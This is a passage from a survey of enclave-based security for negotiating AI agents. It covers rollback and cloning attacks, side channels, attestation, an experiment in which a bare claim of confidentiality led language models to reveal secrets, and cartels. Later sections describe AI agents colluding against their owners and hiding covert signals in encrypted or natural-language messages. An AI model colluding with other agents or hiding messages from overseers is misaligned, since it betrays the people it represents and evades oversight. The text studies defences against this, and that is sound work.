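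Dörre also offers a way to check a longer computation with a second machine, possibly from another vendor. The first machine runs the program and records every event that could have gone differently, such as the arrival of a message. The second repeats the run from the recording and compares the results. The outcome is secure if either machine behaves honestly. This would address one difficulty with running a joint program twice, since the second run follows the recorded choices instead of making its own. The method is slower than a normal run, though.

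### Formal models of imperfect enclaves

Most security proofs for enclaves start from the ideal version that Pass and colleagues defined, in which the host can see and change nothing inside. Martinico and Kohlweiss (2025), in *AGATE*, doubt that any real product fits this description, and they make the definition adjustable. A protocol designer specifies three things:

- **Features**: what the enclave program can call on, such as trusted storage that the host cannot reset.
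- **Attacks**: what the host can do to the enclave besides giving it inputs, such as returning it to an earlier state.
- **Attestation contents**: which facts the signature covers, and how much it reveals about the machine.

The hosting arrangements differ in who can use the listed attacks. With a neutral host, neither agent can use them unless the host cooperates. When the buyer hosts the shared enclave, only the buyer can use them, and they affect both sides' secrets. With a pair of enclaves, each agent can use them on its own machine.

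Martinico and Kohlweiss also show that if a weak enclave combined with an extra protocol behaves just like a stronger enclave, any proof that assumes the stronger one also holds for the combination. In their example, the host can return the weak enclave to an earlier state, and a protocol that uses trusted storage prevents this. In the sale, that protocol would stop a buyer who hosts the enclave from restarting the program to try one limit after another. Martinico and Kohlweiss present their work as theory and don't claim to describe any particular product.

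Dörre instead designs protocols that lose security gradually. In one of them, two parties jointly train a decision tree, a simple prediction model, on their combined data. If the enclaves work perfectly, nothing leaks. If an attacker can see which parts of memory the program uses, some information leaks. If the attacker can see everything inside the enclaves, the leak is no worse than if the parties had used the underlying cryptographic protocol without enclaves. An agent can therefore decide beforehand whether it would accept the worst case.

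Rezabek and colleagues apply the AGATE model to location. They define an ideal enclave that can also prove which cloud it runs in. They then prove that their protocol achieves the same thing even if the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that hardware signatures can't be forged, so it covers a buyer who relays messages between his own server and one in the cloud, but not a buyer who has already extracted a signing key at home. Sakurai's comparison of processor identifiers is meant to stop that second buyer too, but the argument for it is informal.

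## How well each design keeps strategies secret

Even if nobody can read an enclave's memory or forge an attestation, each side can learn something about the other's strategy, because the host controls when an enclave starts and stops and both owners see the result.

### What the result reveals

In the sale, the seller submits 60 and gets a price of 80. She knows the price is the midpoint, so she doubles it, subtracts her own number and gets the buyer's 100. The buyer can work out her 60 the same way.

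This leak happens in both designs, because the seller needs only the rule, her own number and the price. Ah-Fat and Huth (2018), in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations*, study the same leak in cryptographic protocols. They point out that the leak comes from the function being computed, so no protocol for computing that function can prevent it. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) extends this reasoning to trusted third parties and trusted hardware.

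Misreporting doesn't necessarily hide the buyer's limit either. In the equilibrium described earlier, the buyer reports 75 and the seller 65, and they trade at 70. The seller can still work out that he reported 75, and if she knows the formula he used to turn his limit into a report, she can reverse it to find his actual limit of 100.

Reducing the leak requires a different rule. Ah-Fat and Huth replace the function with an approximate one that adds randomness, chosen to give the most privacy for a given loss of accuracy. A simpler option is to round the price. One of Ah-Fat and Huth's measures of privacy is the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127, and a seller at 60 sees a price of 80.

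| Rule | What the seller learns about his limit | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | It is 100 | Certain |
| Midpoint, rounded to the nearest 20 | It is between 80 and 119 | 1 in 40 |
| Fixed price of 80 | It is at least 80 | 1 in 48 |

Like a fixed price, rounding loses some sales. If the seller's minimum is 65 and the buyer's maximum is 69, the rounded price would be 60, which the seller would refuse.

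However, a fixed price removes the incentive to lie as well as revealing little. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a 1987 result by Hagerty and Rogerson that only fixed prices need to be considered when maximising the gains from trade under three conditions. The rule must make honesty each side's best policy, never leave anyone worse off for taking part, and balance the budget.

However, someone has to choose the price, and a broker who learns it from past deals can leak information about those deals. According to the same paper, some of the data used by the best current learning methods is easy to recover. The paper proposes differentially private methods, which limit how much any one person's data can affect the result.

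A rule can also reveal more than necessary to whoever runs it. In *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, Haupt and Hitzig (2021) study which rules a designer can run by asking one agent at a time yes-or-no questions, without learning more than the outcome requires. This is possible for an auction where the winner pays her own bid, but not for one where she pays the second-highest bid. It is also possible for a fixed-price sale, where the program asks the seller whether she accepts a price of 80 and asks the buyer only if she does. Neither limit has to leave its owner's machine, so this sale suits an own-program pair, whereas the midpoint rule needs both limits in one place.

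### Running the deal again

Suppose the seller can run the program repeatedly against the same buyer strategy with new inputs, and the program outputs only "deal" or "no deal". She first submits 64 and gets a deal, so the buyer's limit is at least 64. She then tries 96 (deal), 112 (no deal), 104 (no deal), 100 (deal), 102 (no deal) and 101 (no deal), which leaves only 100. Each run halves the possibilities, so seven runs are enough for 128 values and twenty for a million.

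Rounding gives little protection against this, because she can change her number one step at a time and watch for the price to jump. A fixed price protects well, because she can't change it and every run gives her the same information about the buyer.

#### How a host gets extra runs

A host can restart a program from an old version of its saved state. The program encrypts this state before saving it, which is called *sealing*, so the host can't read or edit it. But according to *The Forking Way* (2024), the program can't distinguish the latest version from an older one. *Chimera* (2026) gives the example of a machine that casts a vote, returns to its earlier state and votes again. In the same way, a host could rerun a strategy that has already used its only permitted run.

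The host can also start several copies of an enclave. SGX prevents the host from duplicating a running enclave's memory, but every enclave running the same program on the same machine can open the same sealed files. If the program has sealed the buyer's limit in one of those files, starting seven copies gives the seller seven tries at discovering it.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* examines 72 published applications and finds 14 vulnerable to copying. Three of the 14 had a defence against rollback, and seven never saved any state. In a password manager, for example, an attacker could use rollbacks or copies to get around the limit on guesses.

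#### Counting the runs

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how several systems protect saved state. For a deal, the method would work roughly as follows.

1. The program computes one hash of everything it needs to remember, including how many runs it has used.
2. It reads a *monotonic counter*, which can only go up, and signs the hash together with the counter's value.
3. After a restart, it compares the value in the saved state with the current one and rejects an old state.

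The program has to record each run before it releases the answer. Otherwise, the host could read the answer and cut the power before the run is counted.

SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud, and counters alone don't stop copying, because several copies can each save a valid state. Of the 72 applications, 11 rely on a trusted third party to prevent such attacks, and nine of those use a blockchain or similar ledger. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi and Chockler, 2025) instead presents a method that spreads the state over several machines. It needs no counters and tolerates rollbacks on any number of machines, as long as rollbacks don't happen too often.

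A single deal needs none of this, because both protocols by Pass and colleagues accept each side's input only once and can run without saving state.

When an agent leaves a strategy running for many deals, it needs a count of the strategy's runs. In a shared enclave, that count must stay correct whatever the host does. The program can record each run on a ledger or require the strategy's owner to approve each run with a fresh message. In an own-program pair, the buyer's strategy stays on his own machine. An ordinary counter is enough there, because he gains nothing by rolling the strategy back to help a seller discover his limit.

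However, the seller could get around that counter by making requests under seven different names. If attestations identify the machine, the buyer's program can allow only one run per processor, so the seller would need another processor for each additional run. The program can't enforce this limit if attestations are anonymous, as the deniability proofs for paired enclaves require.

### Hostile strategies side by side

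When two parties submit programs to a shared enclave, each program can try to spy on the other. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared enclave designed for this situation.

1. The parties agree on a manifest. It lists the participants and their programs, which data each program may read, and who receives each output.
2. One party sends the manifest to the enclave, which locks it and refuses any replacement.
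3. Each party checks an attestation that covers the enclave's software and the key that signed the manifest, and then submits its program and data.
4. The enclave rejects any program that requests access the manifest doesn't grant. It runs the others in sandboxes that don't share memory.

In tests on an AMD server, the slowdown ranged from negligible to about twofold, depending on how a program used memory. The prototype doesn't yet encrypt its network traffic or verify who is submitting a program.

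The manifest controls which channels exist but not what programs send through them. It also doesn't stop a program from learning secrets through timing or memory use. Thijsman and colleagues leave that protection to the sandbox and the hardware, and suggest separate virtual machines when the stakes are higher.

Such leaks can matter a great deal in a negotiation. If the seller's agent is a language model that deliberates longer over offers close to its limit, the buyer's program can find that limit by timing the replies, even if every rejection uses the same words. Programs on one processor may also share a cache, a small store of recently used data, and each can detect when another pushes its data out. CloneBuster, a tool from the study of the 72 applications, uses this effect as a defence. It fills part of the cache and monitors it for disturbances from a second copy of the same enclave.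 Its accuracy score reached 0.99 out of 1 even with a busy application in the background.

Language models add another risk because, while generating text, they keep a working record of the conversation, called the KV cache, in the graphics processor's memory. Forough and colleagues cite a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals, which let one user of a shared graphics processor read this record from another user's current or earlier session. The record can be enough to reconstruct the conversation word for word.

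The supervisor program can limit these leaks by giving every turn a fixed length, running one strategy at a time and clearing shared memory in between, but this slows the negotiation. The supervisor could also put the strategies in separate enclaves. *Sharing is caring* (2026) presents MICA, a system in which programs that distrust each other run in separate enclaves and the attestation covers the permitted channels between them. Some timing leaks may remain, though, if the enclaves share a machine.

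Two enclaves on separate machines, each running its own side's program, avoid leaks through shared memory, although each side can still time the other's replies. If both enclaves run the same joint program, they avoid these leaks only when the inputs are simple data. If the inputs are strategies that the program runs, each machine runs both sides' strategies, which could then leak through shared memory.

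### What measurements and messages reveal

In an own-program pair, the buyer gives the seller his program's measurement, which is a hash of the program. She can't work backwards from the hash to the program, but she can test guesses. Suppose he takes a well-known open-source program and writes his limit into it. If she can build the program exactly as he did, she can make 128 versions, one for each possible limit, and see which one's hash matches. She can do this without running the deal, and he has no way to notice.

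The buyer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the program's data, which leaves the seller too many versions to try. He can also load his limit after the program starts, so the initial measurement doesn't cover it. But according to *They don't care about this* (2026), Intel TDX has four measurement registers that can change while the program runs. If the program records a hash of the limit in one of them, the seller can test guesses again.

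A random number also stops the seller from recognising the program, unless the buyer tells her the number. If he doesn't, she needs some other reason to trust the program.

#### Proving a property of secret code

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to prove facts about a program without revealing it, using two extra enclaves whose software anyone can inspect.

1. The buyer gives his source code to a *builder* enclave. It compiles the code and signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
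2. He gives the same source code to an *auditor* enclave. It runs agreed tests and signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the results.
3. The seller checks that both statements name the same source and build settings, and that the measurement matches the program she is dealing with.

The other party learns the auditor's results, the test settings and some hashes, but doesn't see the buyer's code. The other party could learn something from the results about how the secret code behaves, which a measurement alone doesn't show. For example, the auditor could check a mathematical proof that the buyer's program never defects against a program that cooperates. For a language model with secret weights, the auditor could report a score on a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

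Audit results can also leak the strategy. If the seller can choose the questions, she can ask whether the limit is at least 64, then at least 96, and find the limit with seven audits. The two sides therefore need to fix the questions in advance. This also protects the seller, because a buyer who chooses the tests could run many and show her only the good results. Imamura warns that a good result shows only that this audit, with these settings, produced it. Testing random inputs without finding a fault doesn't prove that there is none.

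So far, the prototype only scans Python scripts for common security flaws and produces audit certificates for them. Because of the cheap physical attacks described earlier, Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host both enclaves. Agents who wanted to avoid a common host may therefore need one for the audit.

#### Messages

Even if a program's code stays secret, its messages show how it behaves. If the buyer's program offers 50, 70, 80, 85 and 87, the shrinking steps suggest that its limit is around 90, or that it was designed to give that impression. In a shared enclave, the owners never see these offers if the program releases only the result. In an own-program pair, the offers go to the other side's machine, whose owner can record them and compare them with offers from earlier deals.

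The buyer can prevent this by dealing only with a program known to keep his offers inside the enclave and erase them. He has to inspect that program or rely on an audit of it. The hosts can still see the number, length and arrival times of the messages the enclaves exchange.

### The value of forgetting

Erasing information can also change what agents are willing to do. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that makes a player forget chosen information. Formally, taking it merges situations the player could otherwise tell apart. The other players see that she has taken it, so they can rely on her ignorance. An enclave can do the same for an AI agent if its attested program erases what the agent learned.

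The paper constructs equilibria in a series of examples but doesn't prove a general theorem about when forgetting helps. In one example, a buyer of secret information pays into escrow, inspects the information, and gets his money back only if he forgets it. Stephenson and colleagues use the same idea when their enclave deletes a failed negotiation.

In another example, a seller gains by forgetting her customer. A buyer visits her shop on two days. He wants one item each day, and its value to him, v, is the same on both days and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

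- **If the seller remembers him**, she charges 0.3 on the first day. If he buys, she charges 0.6 on the second day, and if not, 0.3 again. He sees this coming and buys on the first day only if v is at least 0.6. She therefore earns 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.45.
- **If she forgets him**, she charges 0.5 on both days. He buys twice if v is at least 0.5, so she averages 0.5.

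The seller gains because the buyer no longer has a reason to hide how much he would pay. But with these prices, the buyer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and their combined gain falls from 0.775 to 0.75. Schlegel and Sun say in their introduction that such mechanisms "strictly dominate" classical solutions, but this example supports that claim only for the seller.

Forgetting can also help a player resist pressure. In a third example, a rug buyer offers $4,000 and the vendor asks for $10,000. Each pretends to be too stubborn to move, and they waste time until one gives in. If the buyer visibly forgets how long they have been haggling, waiting can't wear him down. The paper constructs an equilibrium in which the vendor concedes, but it considers only the case where one side can forget.

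Rollback threatens all of these arrangements, because a host that can restore the state from before the erasure can recover the information. In an own-program pair, forgetting also fails if the program has already passed the information to its owner.

### The NDAI zone experiment

These arguments assume that an agent speaks more freely when it knows that the enclave will erase the conversation. *Security awareness in LLM agents*, by Bottazzi and Park, tests whether language models do so. In an earlier experiment, Bottazzi and Park had models play the board game Diplomacy with confidential negotiations of this kind. The players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected stronger ones.

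In the new experiment, a model acts for an inventor and answers a buyer's agent that asks for the full technical details. The experiment covered ten models, ten inventions and four conditions, with five runs of each combination, or 2,000 runs in all.

- **No enclave**: the instructions say that the model isn't in an enclave and that its messages may leak.
- **Claimed enclave**: the instructions say that it is in an enclave that erases the negotiation if there is no deal.
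- **Successful attestation**: the instructions make the same claim and tell the model to call a verification tool, which reports success.
- **Failed attestation**: the instructions are the same, but the tool reports failure.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| Model | No enclave | Claimed enclave | Successful attestation | Failed attestation |
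|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
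| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **Average** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

A failed attestation made every model disclose less than it did with no enclave. When attestation succeeded, seven models disclosed more than they did with the bare claim and three disclosed less, so the average barely changed.

The claim alone raised the average by almost half, which is a security problem. GPT-5.2 revealed nearly everything because of a sentence in its instructions. Anyone who can write that sentence, such as a dishonest operator who runs the agent outside an enclave, could get the invention without attacking the hardware.

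The low scores after a successful attestation are harder to interpret. In that condition, at least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing. The two attestation conditions also added a tool and an instruction to use it, so the tool call itself may have disrupted some replies. A low score also doesn't necessarily indicate distrust. The instructions told the models to balance progress against the risk of leaks and mentioned that real enclaves are imperfect, so a careful negotiator might hold back in its first message.

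No model ran in a real enclave. The tool returned a few lines of made-up results, so the models reacted to a report that verification had succeeded and didn't check a signature themselves. An owner can leave that check to ordinary code, which gives the model the invention only if the attestation is valid. This keeps the invention out of a fake enclave, but a cautious model may still hold back in a real one.

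## Collusion

A host may help one agent cheat the other. Operators who each hold part of a secret may combine their parts. The two agents may also cooperate at the expense of a customer or their own owners. Putting an enclave on each side removes the outside host but not the other kinds of collusion, and it makes some of them harder to notice.

### A host that sides with one agent

Suppose the seller auctions her goods through a shared enclave whose host secretly works with one of the bidders. Even if the hardware keeps the bids secret, the host can delay, reorder or withhold messages, as *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) assumes. An auctioneer can also abandon the auction or fail to pass on the transactions that settle it.

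A host and a bidder can profit by colluding to hold back a single rival bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100, 90 and 50, the winner pays 90. If the host leaves out the 90, the same bidder wins but pays 50, and the host and the bidder can share the 40 that the seller loses.

*Trustee* (2019), a design for second-price auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a defence against a host that withholds bids. Bidders post encrypted bids on the blockchain, but the enclave has no trustworthy connection to it and receives only the bids that the host passes in. The auction's contract on the blockchain therefore checks that the enclave used every posted bid, and penalises the auctioneer if any were left out.

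The host could satisfy this check and still cheat by running several copies of the enclave. It would give one copy all the bids and publish that result, then give the other copies fewer bids and work out individual bids from how the results differ. In Trustee, a copy has to advance a hardware counter before it names a winner, so only one copy can succeed in each auction. But SGX doesn't offer such counters in the cloud. A contract can also settle complaints about missing bids, but *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) notes that this reveals the bid and who made it.

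Two agents settling one deal are better protected, because in the single-server protocol each finds its own message on the enclave's signed list and the enclave waits for both to approve. The host can still sell control over the order of delivery. Acting alone, the buyer could stall by withholding his approval, but only before he knew the price. With the host's help, he can see the price first, infer the seller's limit of 60, and then decide whether she receives her copy of the result. If she doesn't, he can blame the network and offer her 61. Sun and colleagues add that an agent may be able to silence a rival without the host's help, by flooding the network so that the mediator never receives the rival's commitment.

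If the hardware fails, the host has far more to offer. In the cross-chain auction design, breaking one enclave exposes the keys that settle the auction, and possibly all the money. In the sale, knowing the seller's limit would save the buyer 20, so he would pay the host up to 20 for it. The seller would have trouble proving the bribe, because a buyer who has bribed the host looks just like one who can't afford more than 60.

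With an enclave on each side, there is no host to bribe. But in a same-program pair, the buyer can get the main advantage of a bribe without paying one, by reading the price from his own machine and withholding his message. The seller can do the same to him, so both sides have an opportunity that a host would give only to the side it favoured. If both owners rent their machines from the same cloud company, there is again a third party to bribe.

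### Operators who pool their shares

A large enough penalty can outweigh a bribe. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how valuable a secret can be before the operators guarding it would rather steal it. The seller splits the secret between enclaves with different operators, so that any k operators can jointly rebuild it but a smaller group learns nothing. Let ω be the secret's value to the thieves, C the penalty each thief pays if the theft is discovered, and p the chance that any one operator exposes the group.

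If those chances are independent, the condition follows in four steps.

1. The whole group escapes notice with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.
2. The thieves share the secret's value equally, so each expects to gain (1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k.
3. Somebody discovers the group with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so each expects to pay [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C.
4. The theft isn't worthwhile if the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty, which means

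ω ≤ kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is about $0.11 million for one operator, $1.12 million for three and $3.47 million for five. Five operators can protect about 31 times as much as one, because each thief gets a smaller share and the group is more likely to get caught.

In the February 2025 version, the intermediate inequality in the main text has pᵏ where it should have the chance of catching a group of k operators. Read literally, pᵏ is the chance that all k operators give themselves away, which shrinks as the group grows. The limit for three operators would then be about $3,000 instead of $1.12 million. The appendix uses a subscript, pₖ, for the chance of catching the group, which leads to the formula above.

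If an invention is worth more than the limit, Stephenson and colleagues have the seller disclose only a part worth no more than the limit. This helps only if she can divide the invention and the buyer still wants the part.

An ordinary shared enclave corresponds to k = 1, since its host alone can expose the secret. Each machine in a same-program pair also corresponds to k = 1, because both machines decrypt both inputs. The pair is probably weaker here, because nobody is likely to catch a buyer who opens his own machine. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit for one operator falls from about $111,000 to $10,000.

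#### Whether detection is independent

The formula is very sensitive to the assumption that each operator's chance of discovery is independent. Suppose all the thieves exploit the same flaw, which leaves traces on either every machine or none. Adding operators then divides the prize further but doesn't make discovery more likely. But a larger conspiracy might attract more attention, since more people could talk. Stephenson and colleagues allow for this by raising k to a power γ in the exponent, so that the group escapes with probability (1 − p) to the power k^γ. The table shows the limits in millions of dollars, again with p = 0.1 and C = $1 million.

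| Operators needed | All discovered or none | Independent | Extra attention (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 3.47 | 64.6 |

For their own estimate, Stephenson and colleagues assume that opening a secret takes three of five cloud companies, that p is 0.5% and that γ is 2. The chance of catching the group is then 4.4%, and the limit is 0.138 times the penalty. They estimate the penalty from a future market for enclave services with $15 billion in annual revenue. At a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, that market is worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each company, which puts the limit at about $1 billion. With independent detection and the same inputs, the limit is only about $340 million. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc.

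*TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) gives a much higher figure, $1.19 trillion. It assumes that anyone with physical access can extract an enclave's secrets, so all the protection comes from the operators' incentives. Its theory keeps independent detection but changes the earlier model in three ways.

- **Recruitment.** A conspirator has to approach other operators, and someone may report the plan before it succeeds. Refusing is therefore always an operator's best choice if it expects everyone else to refuse.
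- **Choice of partners.** The thieves recruit the operators with the least to lose. The plan must still be worthwhile for whichever recruit has the most to lose.
- **Time.** Someone who can secretly see upcoming trades on a stock market can't take the value of the whole market at once. The thieves get only a fraction, β, of the system's value before others notice or fix the problem.

If F is the penalty for the recruit with the most to lose, and P is the chance of catching a group of K, the highest safe value is

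K × F × P / [(1 − P) × β].

This is the same condition as before, with the prize reduced to β times the system's value. The baseline uses K = 3, P = 15%, F = $135 billion and β = 6%. The penalty, F, is a 7.5% fall in the market value of a $1.8 trillion company. The value of P comes from a 1991 study by Bryant and Eckard, who put a price-fixing cartel's risk of getting caught at 13% to 17% a year.

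Shamis and colleagues drop the independence assumption in these calculations. When they raise K from 3 to 7, they keep P at 15%, so the safe value rises only in proportion to K, to about $2.8 trillion. If each operator's individual risk stayed at the 5.3% implied by the baseline, P would rise to 32% and the safe value to $7.3 trillion. Holding P fixed is the more cautious choice, since nobody has measured how often operators who steal secrets get caught.

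Other inputs are less conservative. The baseline gives the thieves' binding recruit the penalty of a top-tier company, although under the theory they recruit the operators with the least to lose. If penalties shrink with rank, as in the paper's formula for unequal companies, the third-largest operator stands to lose $45 billion, and the safe value falls to about $400 billion. The time periods also don't match, because 15% is an annual risk while 6% is roughly a month's turnover on a stock market. A monthly risk of 1.3% would lower the baseline to about $92 billion, although thieves may also get caught after they stop.

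The reduction for time shouldn't apply to the sale of an invention, because a thief who copies the invention once has all of it. β is then 1, and the baseline limit is about $71 billion. That would still cover almost any deal between two agents, but only if the guardians are three very large companies, because operators with little to lose can protect only small deals, however good their hardware.

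### Cartels with enforceable promises

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is good for the two players but may be bad for everyone else. Suppose two suppliers agree to charge a customer 80 instead of 60. Each would gain by undercutting the other, and neither can ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. This makes cartels fragile, but an enclave can enforce the agreement instead. Sun and colleagues list price collusion between algorithms, on online marketplaces and at petrol stations, among the harms software agents can do.

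The closest worked-out case is vote-buying. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) studies DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on proposals using cryptocurrency accounts. A voter who takes a bribe could still vote the other way. A "Dark DAO" prevents this with *key encumbrance*, which restricts what the owner of a secret key can do with it.

1. An enclave generates the voter's key, so she never holds a copy.
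2. The enclave's program lets the briber use the key to cast the votes that she has sold.
3. It lets her use the same key to manage her money, as long as she doesn't break the terms of the exchange.

The briber has no other power over the key, and neither side needs to trust the other or a go-between. Coercion-resistant voting systems are meant to make bought votes worthless. *Liquefaction* (2024) observes that their designers didn't consider this arrangement, and that Dark DAOs defeat all of their definitions of coercion resistance.

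A cartel could encumber the keys its members use to sign bids. In the shared design, one enclave would hold both suppliers' keys, compare their costs, let the cheaper supplier win at 80, and divide the profit. In an own-program pair, each supplier's enclave would check the other's measurement and then refuse to sign any bid below 80.

The promise binds a supplier's key rather than the company itself, so the supplier could still undercut the cartel under another name unless the customer accepts bids only from registered suppliers. Customers may introduce registration to keep auctions honest, but it would also strengthen the cartel.

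The host of a shared enclave knows who connected and can often identify the program, so investigators have someone to question. If each side has its own enclave, only the cartel's members need to know who connected or which program ran. Anonymous attestations also help a cartel by making it harder for an informer to prove who took part.

### Agents that collude against their owners

AI agents could also work together against the people they represent. The buyer's agent might pay 95 for goods it could have bought for 80, in return for a favour from the seller's agent in a later deal. The buyer's budget would still limit his loss. Stephenson and colleagues list agent collusion as a limitation of their model, but they then discuss a different problem, errors that grow with an invention's complexity.

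A shared enclave that erases the negotiation makes collusion hard to discover, because the owners see only the price. In an own-program pair, the buyer could have his enclave show him every message his agent sends, if the seller's program accepts an enclave that does this. Even then, he might miss a signal hidden in a message.

#### How a secure protocol can carry a hidden signal

Cryptographic messages are good places to hide signals. Encrypting the same number twice normally gives two different results, because the encryption includes fresh random numbers. An agent that wants to send a secret "yes" can encrypt its offer repeatedly until the last bit of the result is 1. This takes two attempts on average, and the result looks like any other encrypted offer.

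*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) explains why collusion is hard to prevent. Secure protocols need randomness, and when messages contain enough of it, players can hide signals in them that nobody can detect. Ordinary security proofs don't address this problem because they assume that dishonest players can already talk to each other. But in poker, two players who can secretly tell each other their cards have a large advantage over the others.

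In their solution, the players fix all their random numbers before the game starts, when they have no cards to signal about yet, partly by exchanging sealed paper envelopes. From then on, each move has exactly one valid message, and the honest players stop the game if they receive anything else. Lepinski and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game in which everyone sees every move, and that for some of these games, public messages alone aren't enough. Players can still signal by coughing or by timing their messages, and they can agree on a plan beforehand.

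Lepinski and colleagues mention a much simpler solution in a footnote, in which the players commit to complete strategies and a secure computation plays the game for them. They reject it because writing out a full strategy for poker would take more symbols than there are elementary particles in the universe. This objection is weaker for software agents, since a program is a compact description of a strategy. A shared enclave that takes in both programs and isolates them therefore comes close to this solution. It stops the agents from exchanging signals with anyone outside during the deal, but the two programs can still signal to each other if the joint program lets them communicate.

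#### A mediator that scrambles the messages

Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, take the opposite approach and add randomness. All messages pass through a mediator, which re-randomises each one, changing its random part but not its content. This removes the "yes" in the last digit and leaves the offer unchanged. One of their motives was the US government's radio spectrum auctions, where bidders had found ways to signal to each other and divide the licences at low prices despite rules against collusion.

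They built protocols of this kind for two basic cryptographic tasks. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extends the method to any computation among any number of parties. It starts from an ordinary secure protocol and runs each step as follows.

1. The party whose turn it is performs a small secure computation with the mediator. The mediator learns the party's next message, with a signature that prevents the mediator from altering it.
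2. The mediator seals the message in a separate cryptographic commitment for each of the other parties. They can't open these commitments, and each one contains fresh randomness from the mediator.
3. At the end, each party performs another secure computation with the mediator and learns its own result.

No party sees another's messages, so parties can't signal through them, but a party could still signal by quitting. In the earlier protocols, a party could choose the round in which it quit, which conveys about ten bits if there are 1,024 rounds. Alwen and colleagues reduce the leak to a single bit by having the mediator fill in dummy messages after someone quits. The others learn at the end that somebody quit, but not who or when.

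The parties must be able to communicate only through the mediator during the protocol. The mediator must choose its random numbers honestly and carry no messages of its own, because a corrupt mediator could pass covert messages between the parties. The parties must also know each other's public keys, or the mediator must handle the keys honestly at the start. Otherwise, it could split the parties into groups that unknowingly run separate computations. If the mediator is corrupt but the keys are sound, the protocol no longer prevents collusion but keeps its ordinary guarantees of privacy and correct results.

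The first demand is the hardest to meet when the participants are people. When the Israeli health fund Maccabi held an auction for insurance companies, it put the bidders in separate rooms, searched them for phones, and had an auctioneer walk from room to room. With AI agents, an enclave's supervisor program can isolate them by denying them network access. Attestation can show that the supervisor scrambles messages as agreed. But the host still controls when messages enter and leave, so it could signal to an agent by delivering a message early or late. To prevent this, the agents have to run entirely inside the enclave, on a schedule that doesn't depend on when the host delivers anything.

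#### Direct channels between paired enclaves

Paired enclaves normally talk to each other directly, and this arrangement makes hidden signals hardest to stop. Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2011) note in *Collusion-Preserving Computation* that collusion-free protocols are impossible in general when every pair of parties shares a direct channel.

Trusted hardware partly solves this problem. *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces the mediator with honestly made hardware tokens and a channel on which everyone sees every message and knows who sent it. The protocol prevents additional collusion as long as nobody quits. It identifies anyone who does, so the paper adds a penalty that makes quitting unprofitable. If an attacker compromises the tokens, the ordinary security guarantees remain.

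This is the nearest theoretical result to a pair of enclaves that can't exchange hidden signals, but using a pair doesn't automatically prevent such signals. An attested program can choose its own random numbers, so its owner can't keep encrypting an offer until the result ends in a digit that suits him. But the owner also hosts the program, and may be able to restart it until it produces a suitable message. He also controls the timing of messages, and nobody else sees them unless the agents agree to publish them.

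#### Signals in the content itself

Scrambling can't remove a signal that is part of the content. If an agent bids 80.13 to suggest that the other should take lot 13, the mediator has to deliver 80.13. Allowing only whole numbers would block that signal but make bids less precise. Lepinski and colleagues accept that players can communicate through their moves in the game, and promise only that the protocol adds no further channel.

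Hidden signals are much harder to remove from conversations between language models. A mediator can change the random part of an encrypted number without changing its content, but a sentence has no separate random part. The supervisor could have another model rewrite each message, which would disturb signals in the choice of words but might also change the offer. The supervisor could instead restrict the agents to a fixed list of moves, such as a price, "accept" or "exit". Even then, two copies of the same model may be able to collude without a signal, since they could arrive at the same plan independently.

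## What happens when a party quits or a machine stops

In a same-program pair, the buyer can read the price from his own machine and disconnect before his number reaches the seller. He then knows her limit, while she has learned nothing, and he can claim that the network failed.

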